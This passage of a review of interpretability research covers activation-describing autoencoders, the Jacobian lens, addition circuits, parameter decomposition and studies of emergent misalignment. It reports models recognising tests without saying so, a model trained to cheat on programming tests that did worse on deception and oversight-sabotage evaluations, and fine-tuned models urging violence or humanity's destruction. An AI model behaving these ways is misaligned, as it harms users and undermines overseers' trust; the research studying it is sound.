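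It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector from a middle or late layer, inserted into a prompt as if it were a word, and writes a description of under 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to produce the original vector. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor gets close. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

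FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The versions in the study scored 0.6–0.8.

The score does not measure readability, and in some early experiments the verbalizer's output became garbled while the score rose. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be computing at a given point in a text. This initial training alone gave a score of 0.3–0.4. The final descriptions keep the style of those summaries, so their fluency comes mostly from the initial training and is not evidence that they are accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries also introduce unknown biases.

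The two copies might still have developed a private code in which ordinary words stand for something else. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes barely lowered the score, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched what the model was using. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description from just before the second line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits to the rest, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the line ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". This worked only about half the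 time, and some of the output was odd. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so adding the difference may just have made that word more likely.

Another experiment avoided that problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number in a prompt that also showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd numbers more common, even though the edit didn't specify a number. However, the behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

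Outside evidence sometimes supports a description. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

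The method can also detect things that the model leaves out of its written output. In 16 sets of tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised the situation as a test. They sampled 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any of these tokens mentioned being tested. They flagged more than 5% of responses in ten sets, and in seven of those, no response mentioned testing in its own text. When the researchers rewrote prompts to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. In a separate experiment, the rate rose when they pushed the model's activations towards the idea of being tested and fell when they pushed them away from it. The percentages are useful only for comparisons, because checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise them.

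### How a false description gets a high score

The main failure is that the descriptions contain made-up details. When Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, the descriptions correctly identified the subject but named a source the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, and further training didn't reduce that rate. The writing also got worse as training went on.

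An example with invented numbers shows why reconstruction doesn't remove such errors. Suppose that the mean activation is zero, and that one activation contains 3 units of "Korean history" and 1 unit of "this sentence is about to end", in directions at right angles. The verbalizer writes that the passage quotes a particular Korean king, who isn't in it. From this, the reconstructor produces 3 units of "Korean history" and nothing else. The squared error is 1² = 1, out of a total of 3² + 1² = 10, so the score for this activation is

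1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

The description scored highly because it mentions a made-up king, a false detail that fits the right subject. It leaves out the information most important for predicting the next token.

The measurements fit this account. The researchers deleted claims one at a time and recorded the effect on reconstruction. On average, deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims on a related subject worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the pattern was noisy for individual passages, so readers can't use reconstruction to decide whether to trust a particular sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for general themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

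Readers can check claims about the input against the text, but claims about the model's internal state are harder to check, and the study didn't measure how often those are false. The verbalizer is a language model and might infer something that the activation doesn't contain. A sparse autoencoder is less able to do this because it applies a much simpler calculation to the activation.

The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool for running code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance. An attribution graph supported this, showing that "ends with 91" features from before the tool call had outweighed the tool's result.

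Compute also limits the method. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so applying the method to every token in a text becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. The method's main training stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips for one open model with 27 billion parameters.

### Words that a model is disposed to say

The other method is limited to single words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) look for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a given word, now or later. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one text, 1 in another and 2 in a third. The method uses the average effect, which is 2.

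Gurnee and colleagues compute how a small change in an activation h at some layer would change the final layer's activations, at the same position and every later one. They average the results over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J for that layer. The averaging is meant to separate the model's general tendency to produce a word from whatever it is doing in one text. Multiplying J by h, then applying the model's usual normalisation and output matrix, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the readout. The researchers call the tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of such rates of change.

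When a model is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout in its middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swap the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activation. If the activation contains 4 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", they change it to 1 unit of "spider" and 4 of "ant" and leave everything else the same. The model's answer then changes from 8 to 6.

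On 50 prompts with an unstated middle step like this one, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. One possible objection is that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8". To test this, the researchers compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answer. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network, as expected if the model works out the animal before the number.

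The directions behind the readout account for at most 10% of an activation's variance, but they have a large effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They represented each item as a vector and split it into a part that the lens can read, with about 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the readable part for another item's put that item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

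This result is also a reason for caution about natural language autoencoders. They leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained, so they could completely miss a component that accounts for 6–7% of the variance. The two studies measured different vectors, so nobody has shown that this happens, but a high reconstruction score doesn't rule it out.

The lens can also mislead, because a word can appear in its readout without affecting the output. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish after the swap, so the word in the readout did not explain the language of the continuation.

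The model can also use information that the readout doesn't show. It can continue a passage with line breaks at about the right width, which requires tracking each line's length, but numbers appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked for the length. Gurnee and colleagues call processing that doesn't depend on these directions automatic, by analogy with global workspace theory, an account of which information in the human brain is available for report and deliberate reasoning. They take no position on whether models have experiences, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, says the results don't settle the question.

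Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers mainly show the next token. The basic version of the lens also covers only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary. Swapping number words gave some of the weakest results. Either the model handles small numbers outside these directions, or its representation of a number doesn't line up with the token for it.

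Both limits affect arithmetic. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the readout in Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths, so it can reveal the intermediate results of a multi-step calculation. But Haiku added 36 and 59 using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which no single token can express.

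## Addition in general: from one prompt to every prompt

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku got 95, but not how it adds in general, because the strength of every edge depends on how active the features were and where the model's attention went on that prompt. Tracing all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would produce 10,000 graphs, and someone would still have to work out what they had in common. Ameisen and colleagues instead looked for connections that stay the same on every prompt.

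### Virtual weights

One feature of a cross-layer transcoder can influence a later one in three ways. It can write to the residual stream at a position where the later feature reads, reach a later feature at another position through an attention head, or act through other features. Leaving aside normalisation, only the first has a fixed strength, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight.

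Each feature has an encoder vector, which is the direction it reads from the stream, and a decoder vector for each layer it writes to. The virtual weight from a source feature i to a target feature j is a dot product:

V_ij = (sum of i's decoder vectors for the layers between them) · (j's encoder vector).

The sum includes the source's own layer but not the target's, because the target reads the stream before its own layer's MLP writes to it. Suppose the source is in layer 3 and the target is in layer 5. The source writes in the direction (1, 0) at layer 3 and (0.5, 1) at layer 4, and the target's encoder is (2, −1). The decoders add up to (1.5, 1), so the virtual weight is 1.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 2. When the source's activation is 3, it adds 6 to the target's input by this route.

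### Interference between features

The 30 million features of Haiku's largest transcoder form about 450 trillion pairs. Because the features' directions overlap in the stream, almost any two have some weight between them. Many of these weights are interference, which comes from the overlap and does nothing useful.

For example, a feature for French wine might have a large weight to a feature for Python loops. Text about wine would then add to the loop feature's input, but if the total never reached that feature's threshold, the weight would have no effect. Someone reading the weights would still see a strong connection between wine and programming.

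Ameisen and colleagues found many such oddities in their 18-layer research model. A feature for saying the name of a game had some of its largest weights to features that seemed unrelated to games. They also checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights (the top one in a million), a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in that sample. Some of those weights may matter in rare texts that the sample missed.

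One remedy is to take into account how often the two features are active together. The expected residual attribution (ERA) multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting it as zero wherever the target is inactive:

ERA_ij = E[a_i × 1(a_j > 0)] × V_ij.

Here a_i and a_j are the activations of the source and target, E is the average over all tokens, and 1(a_j > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise.

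| Virtual weight | How often both are active | Source's activation at those times | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Never | – | 0 |
| 0.2 | On 1 token in 100 | 3 | 0.01 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.006 |

The larger weight drops out, and the smaller one gets a positive score.

Weak activations are often harder to interpret than strong ones, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

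TWERA_ij = (E[a_i × a_j] / E[a_j]) × V_ij.

Suppose the target in the second pair has an activation of 4 when the source is active, and 1 on another 3 tokens in 100. The first average is 0.01 × 3 × 4 = 0.12 and the second is 0.01 × 4 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.07, so the score is (0.12 / 0.07) × 0.2 ≈ 0.34. Dividing by the target's average activation also keeps a connection from getting a low score just because its target is rarely active.

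When the researchers ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of those at the top made sense. Sensible connections that already had large weights, such as one to a feature for ultimate frisbee, stayed near the top.

TWERA can also change the ranking too much. For example, suppose two targets always have the same strength when active. The first has a weight of 0.02, and its source always accompanies it with an activation of 3, so the score is 0.06. The second has a weight of 0.5, but its source has an activation of 3 only 2% of the times the target is active and is otherwise inactive, so the score is 0.03. The smaller weight ranks higher because its features always occur together. Ameisen and colleagues found many tiny weights with high scores, so TWERA does more than remove interference.

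Inhibition causes a different error. A familiar name suppresses Haiku's "can't answer" features. If the suppression were perfect, the name's features and the "can't answer" features would never be active together, and their score would be 0, the same as for two unrelated features. Both formulas also omit influence that passes through attention. One could calculate a separate weight through every attention head, but these weights would be hard to interpret without knowing where each head attends and when, and they would omit the effects of several heads acting in sequence.

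### Plotting a feature on a grid

Researchers can restrict the analysis to features active on a narrow task instead of correcting the weights with statistics. Two-digit addition suits this because all 10,000 inputs fit on a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. Colouring each cell by a feature's activation at the equals sign shows which sums the feature responds to. Diagonal stripes mean it responds to certain totals, and a regular grid of dots means it responds to particular last digits in the two numbers.

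The plots show things that examples of ordinary text don't, such as whether a feature looks up 6 and 9 or detects any sum ending in 5. If each feature worked perfectly, the lookup feature for 6 and 9 in either order would be active in 200 cells of the grid, and the feature for sums ending in 5 would be active in 1,000.

Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and examined the virtual weights between them. For the 18-layer model, which gets 98.6% of these sums right, they published a map of 2,931 features. These form about 4.3 million pairs, but most of the connections made sense once the researchers knew what the features at each end did on the grid.

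The map shows a more general version of the circuit for 36 + 59. Features for individual numbers feed lookup features, which feed features for the sum. A feature for answers ending in 5 receives input from the lookup features for 6 and 9, for 7 and 8, and so on. The graph for 36 + 59 could show only the lookup feature for 6 and 9. Lookup features also raise the scores of matching answers directly, and rough-size features do the same for answers in the right range. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

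This is more general, because one set of connections now covers thousands of sums. But the weights belong to the replacement model, and the interventions that supported the separate routes were on individual prompts. The map also starts after attention has brought the two numbers to the equals sign. The plots are complete only for these 10,000 prompts, but the lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside them, in journal citations.

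Outside arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues found connections that hold across all prompts mostly hard to understand. They had some success with Haiku's feature for harmful requests, which receives input from features for specific kinds of harm, even though no grid can list every possible harmful request.

### The bag of heuristics

Other researchers had already reached a similar account of arithmetic without a replacement model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in four open models, the largest being Llama 3 70B. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each favour some answers. This is something between learning a general method for arithmetic and memorising the answers.

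When Llama 3 8B works out 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to properties such as whether the first number is even, so the model can reach 158 without any single rule that identifies it.

An invented example shows how such rules can combine to solve 36 + 59. Suppose one rule adds 2 to the score of every number from 88 to 97, and another adds 2 to the score of every number ending in 5. Then 95 gets 4, and no other number gets more than 2.

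Nikankin and colleagues used patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for arithmetic, then ranked the neurons in 16 of its middle and late layers. About 200 neurons in each layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer arithmetic prompts correctly. They plotted each of these neurons on a grid of inputs and compared the plot with a list of candidate rules. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap exceeded 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

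Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other prompts. The drop was only partial because several rules support each answer and some neurons don't respond to every prompt they should.

In a more demanding test, the researchers used a prompt's numbers and correct answer to predict which rules the model would need, then removed neurons labeled with those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons labeled with other rules. This is good evidence that the labels capture something the model uses, since the neurons were chosen by their labels rather than by their activity on that prompt.

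The circuit's average faithfulness score of 0.96 is less convincing. It depends on the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so the circuit can score well even when it ranks a wrong answer first. For example, if the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.95. If the ratio were 0.5 with every part ablated, the circuit's faithfulness would be (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.9.

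The rules also explain the model's successes better than its mistakes. On average, prompts that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more applicable neurons than prompts it got right, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain the mistakes. Those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, but such a small average difference can't predict which sums the model will get wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues chose the candidate rules themselves, so they may have missed patterns that people don't naturally look for. All four models read multi-digit numbers as single tokens, and the researchers note that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

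Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules in Haiku and the 18-layer model. The agreement is not fully independent, because they borrowed the idea of plotting features on a grid from Nikankin and colleagues. They added an account of how the rules connect. They describe the result as a "graph of heuristics", in which simple rules about the inputs feed more precise rules about the sum.

### Circles and heuristics

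*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* says that models don't use a robust algorithm, but Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe one in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three mid-sized models and found that each represents numbers on a generalised helix, a shape that combines position along a line with position around circles. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating the helices for those numbers, a method they call the Clock algorithm.

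On a circle where ten steps make a full turn, this gives the last digit. The number 36 sits at 6/10 of a turn, or 216 degrees, and 59 sits at 9/10, or 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees. Half a turn is five steps, so the sum ends in 5.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Ameisen and colleagues see their precise and approximate features as versions of the same method, and some of their plots look like those of the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark explained with waves. But other important features, such as one for numbers that start with 9, don't fit a description based on circles. The helix is a shorter explanation and may be easier to remember, but the rules are more useful for predicting which neurons to remove to break a particular sum.

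### Does removing interference give a readable model?

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference was a major reason for tracing single prompts. They also suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to explaining models in general, though they ask readers to have low confidence in every claim in this informal note.

They consider two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between a network's actual weight and the ideal weight it approximates in a limited space. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it would improve the network's predictions or leave them unchanged. In a toy network trained twice from different random starts, only the useful weights agreed between runs. In a more realistic toy network, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so deleting the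 small ones would not solve the problem.

An explanation that leaves out interference weights is easier to read but less faithful, because those weights are part of the network's computation. Olah and colleagues think it is probably safe to ignore these weights for many questions about AI alignment, though they are not fully convinced. They also mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network. If so, ignoring interference would be a mistake when studying adversarial examples.

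In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output token is the one for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the model's predictions, it makes them worse.

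The researchers rewrote the model as 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. They estimated how much each weight changes the model's output and removed the weights with the smallest estimated effects first.

| Share of virtual weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 331 million | 0 |
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
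| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

The model's training loss was about 3.33, so removing 70% of the weights did very little harm. But the remaining 99 million weights are still far too many to read and outnumber the original parameters by more than 30 to 1. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights helped the model's predictions on average, so a better filter alone would probably still leave a long list. Turner and colleagues suspect that researchers need different units, in which the same computation would take fewer connections.

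Their result is also a reason for caution about reading general circuits straight from a transcoder's weights. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) proposes doing this for vision transformers because a cross-layer transcoder's weights don't change from one input to the next. That is true, but the weight from "IN" to "utions" doesn't change either, so a constant weight isn't necessarily part of a general circuit.

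### Decomposing the parameters

Other research looks for new units in the model's parameters instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) writes the full list of parameters as a sum of components, only a few of which should matter on any one input. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called that method impractical because it takes too much compute and is sensitive to settings. They offered a version for small models that takes less compute.

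In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into pieces that each read one direction from the input and write one direction to the output. The model used about 10,000 pieces overall and needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. Some pieces in the attention layers span several heads, so the method covers a part of the model that virtual weights between transcoder features leave out.

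The training procedure is meant to make explanations of single inputs add up to a general one. If an adding model were split into 10,000 pieces, one for each two-digit sum, and each piece gave the right output by itself, every explanation would be short and match the model's output exactly, but together they would only be a list of answers. Bushnaq and colleagues use a similar example to argue for a stricter test, in which removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, fully or partly, must leave the output almost unchanged. The list of answers would fail if keeping the piece for 27 + 38 disrupted the model's answer to 36 + 59. If the pieces pass, combining those needed for each sum gives a set that handles both.

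Checking every combination is impossible, so the procedure tries random ones and also searches for the most damaging. The finished decomposition holds up only when that search is short. After 20 search steps, the altered model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 (0 would mean they were identical), and after 320 steps they diverged by 40.2. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore affect the predictions a great deal.

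Dropping the pieces marked as having no importance also made the predictions worse. With all the pieces, the model's loss was 2.72, almost the same as the original's 2.71. With those pieces dropped, it was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how strict the test should be. If it is too strict, the search can exploit random noise in otherwise idle parts of the network, and the test would reject explanations that most people would accept. They suggest requiring the decomposition to withstand the combinations that researchers are likely to use. This is a sensible standard for editing a model, but it gives less assurance about behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

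Olah and colleagues question whether the parameters are a sum of separate mechanisms. Suppose a network must double two features that are never active together, and it stores them as positive and negative values of the same number. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own component with a weight of 2, the components would sum to 4 instead of 2. One could treat the shared weight as a single component, but Olah and colleagues say this seems less natural when features share a weight only partly.

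Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem in some of their decompositions. A piece sometimes took part in two unrelated computations, one when its input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They added a penalty on pieces that are needed often, to encourage the method to split them, but they are not confident that this penalty is the best choice.

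## Emergent misalignment: explaining a broad disposition

Researchers studying addition knew the right answer to every sum and could plot every input on a grid. Neither is possible for a disposition, which is a tendency, such as deceiving people or refusing dangerous requests, that appears across many kinds of prompt. In 2025 Betley and colleagues came across an example when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment.

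### Insecure code and harmful advice

The training data was 6,000 requests for Python help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that after this training, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear when Betley and colleagues used secure code or insecure code framed as educational. The educational version is the more informative control because it shows that insecure code alone is not enough to cause the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the conversation implies about why the assistant is writing the code.

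The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, according to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The 6% is the better estimate of how broad the effect was.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, using 240 unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1's completion was about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but described a murder at gunpoint after training on insecure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open models showed it in both training runs, and those two each have more than 200 billion parameters.

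Smaller models can also become misaligned. Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations instead of code, and got misaligned answers 40% of the time from models with only 14 billion parameters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a study of Qwen2.5 models, found a low rate of misalignment, but the misaligned answers were broad in content. The model and the training data therefore both affect how easily misalignment appears.

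### OpenAI's persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for a cause. They first showed that training the model on wrong advice in any of eight fields had the same effect as training it on insecure code. For example, after training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o listed robbing a bank first when asked for quick ways to make money.

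They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran both versions of the model on 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
3. They tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations at every token. They kept the ten that most affected misalignment, using steering weak enough that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.

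The most influential feature responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the toxic persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Its activity also rose more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

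The researchers argue that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice, because doing so makes the training examples easier to predict. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model does too.

The toxic persona feature was also useful on data that the researchers hadn't used to select it. When they mixed good and bad training examples, the feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, although the model still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but did worse on separate tests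 of deception and sabotaging oversight.

Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment quickly. Training the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and the same amount of training on good health advice lowered it to 0.5%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution about such results in *An Emergent Mirage*. In their experiments, an open model recovered after only 40 examples of safe financial advice and then resisted further training on bad answers. But the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again.

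### What a persona leaves unexplained

Steering supports the claim that the car-advice model would be less likely to suggest robbing a bank if its toxic persona were weaker. It doesn't show how a question about money activated the persona, or how the persona led the model to suggest bank robbery rather than some other crime. Researchers therefore have a general cause but no account of how it produced any particular answer. This is the opposite of the addition example, where they could explain one sum but struggled to generalise the explanation.

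The toxic persona feature is also only a partial explanation. Steering GPT-4o with it made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it get more facts wrong, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models showed a mix of bad behaviour that matched the effects of any single feature. Wang and colleagues say that understanding how the features interact may require studying circuits. They also note that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had a test for it.

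### One shared direction, or several

Soligo and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method, with no autoencoder. They took the average activation over a model's misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned answers. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives a direction v. Researchers can then steer an activation h by adding a multiple of v, or ablate the direction by removing whatever part of h lies along it:

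h − (h · v)v.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1). Their dot product is 2, so ablation leaves (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is 0. Adding 3v to h instead would raise the dot product to 5.

Steering with this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made several misaligned models more aligned. Directions from models trained on different datasets were also alike, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. This suggested that emergent misalignment has a similar internal representation whichever bad examples produce it.

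Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. The datasets that gave such similar directions all consisted of requests for advice. In the open model Olmo-3.1-32B, they found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. Ablating the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

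That increase is hard to explain if both directions represent misalignment in general. But the result comes from one model and one layer. Directions also overlap, so removing one can disturb other information the model stores. A comparison with random directions would help show whether removing this one has an unusual effect. The low similarity between the directions is stronger evidence against a universal misalignment direction.

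Data format also affects how strong the misalignment is. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

A disposition such as emergent misalignment might be harder to explain than a single output. There is no single output token to trace back from, and the model may use different mechanisms on different prompts. The human label for the disposition may not match anything the model represents, and researchers may lack agreed examples for checking an explanation.

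### No single token to trace back from

To explain why GPT-2 chose "Mary", researchers could trace the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". But a harmful answer may be hundreds of tokens long, and a judge scores it as a whole. Tracing the first token of "Rob a bank" would at best explain why the model chose that crime over another.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026) get around this in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* by tracing a direction instead of a token. They made three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and computed a misalignment direction for each from the same 50 pairs of good and bad answers. They then patched one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned version into the original, and measured how far this turned the original's activation at the end of the prompt towards the misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads tested ranked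 in the top five on this measure for all three versions.

To test whether these heads matter, they had each model write new answers with the outputs of its top five heads replaced by those from the original model.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers with no heads replaced | Top five replaced | Five random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
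| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. These effects are large but come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The overlap between the models' top heads is weaker evidence. The medical model wrote all the answers used to compute the directions, so shared wording may have made the directions more alike.

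The lack of a single output token is therefore a practical problem that researchers can partly solve. But when Haseeb and Tahir patched all five heads into the original model at once, they reproduced only about 22% of the medical model's shift towards its direction, and about half of the shift in the other two models. The trace also stops before the model writes its first word, so it doesn't show how the direction shapes the answer.

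### One label, many behaviours

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models, fine-tuned on 13 datasets, for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattering the user. Models with similar overall misalignment rates often had very different mixtures of these behaviours. OpenAI's researchers had already noticed that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations.

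Most of this evidence compares one model with another. It doesn't show that a single model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, which would be a more serious problem for explaining that model. Haseeb and Tahir found a hint that it might. Replacing the three shared heads shifted all three models away from a misaligned answer on eight of the nine test prompts, but towards one on the ninth.

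Misalignment also varies across prompts, and researchers can partly predict how. Li and colleagues measured the distance from each of 822 test prompts to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to the closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, so predictions for a single prompt are probably less accurate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

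Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the persona explanation. When they instructed four models to be evil, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the same models after fine-tuning on insecure code. Olmo was an exception, with −0.66 under the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning. The result counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model completely to an evil character. But fine-tuning could still strengthen a persona, and prompts similar to the training data could activate it most.

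### Probing for harmful intent

The human label may also not match any single representation in the model. "Harmful intent" is a useful category for people who run a chatbot, but a model might represent threats, weapons and fraud separately and have no representation of the whole category.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. A sparse-autoencoder probe does the same with the strengths of a few features. If those features match real concepts, the sparse-autoencoder probe should work better on unfamiliar data. For example, if most of the harmful training prompts happen to be long, a probe on the raw activations might learn to detect length, while a probe limited to features for weapons and fraud could not.

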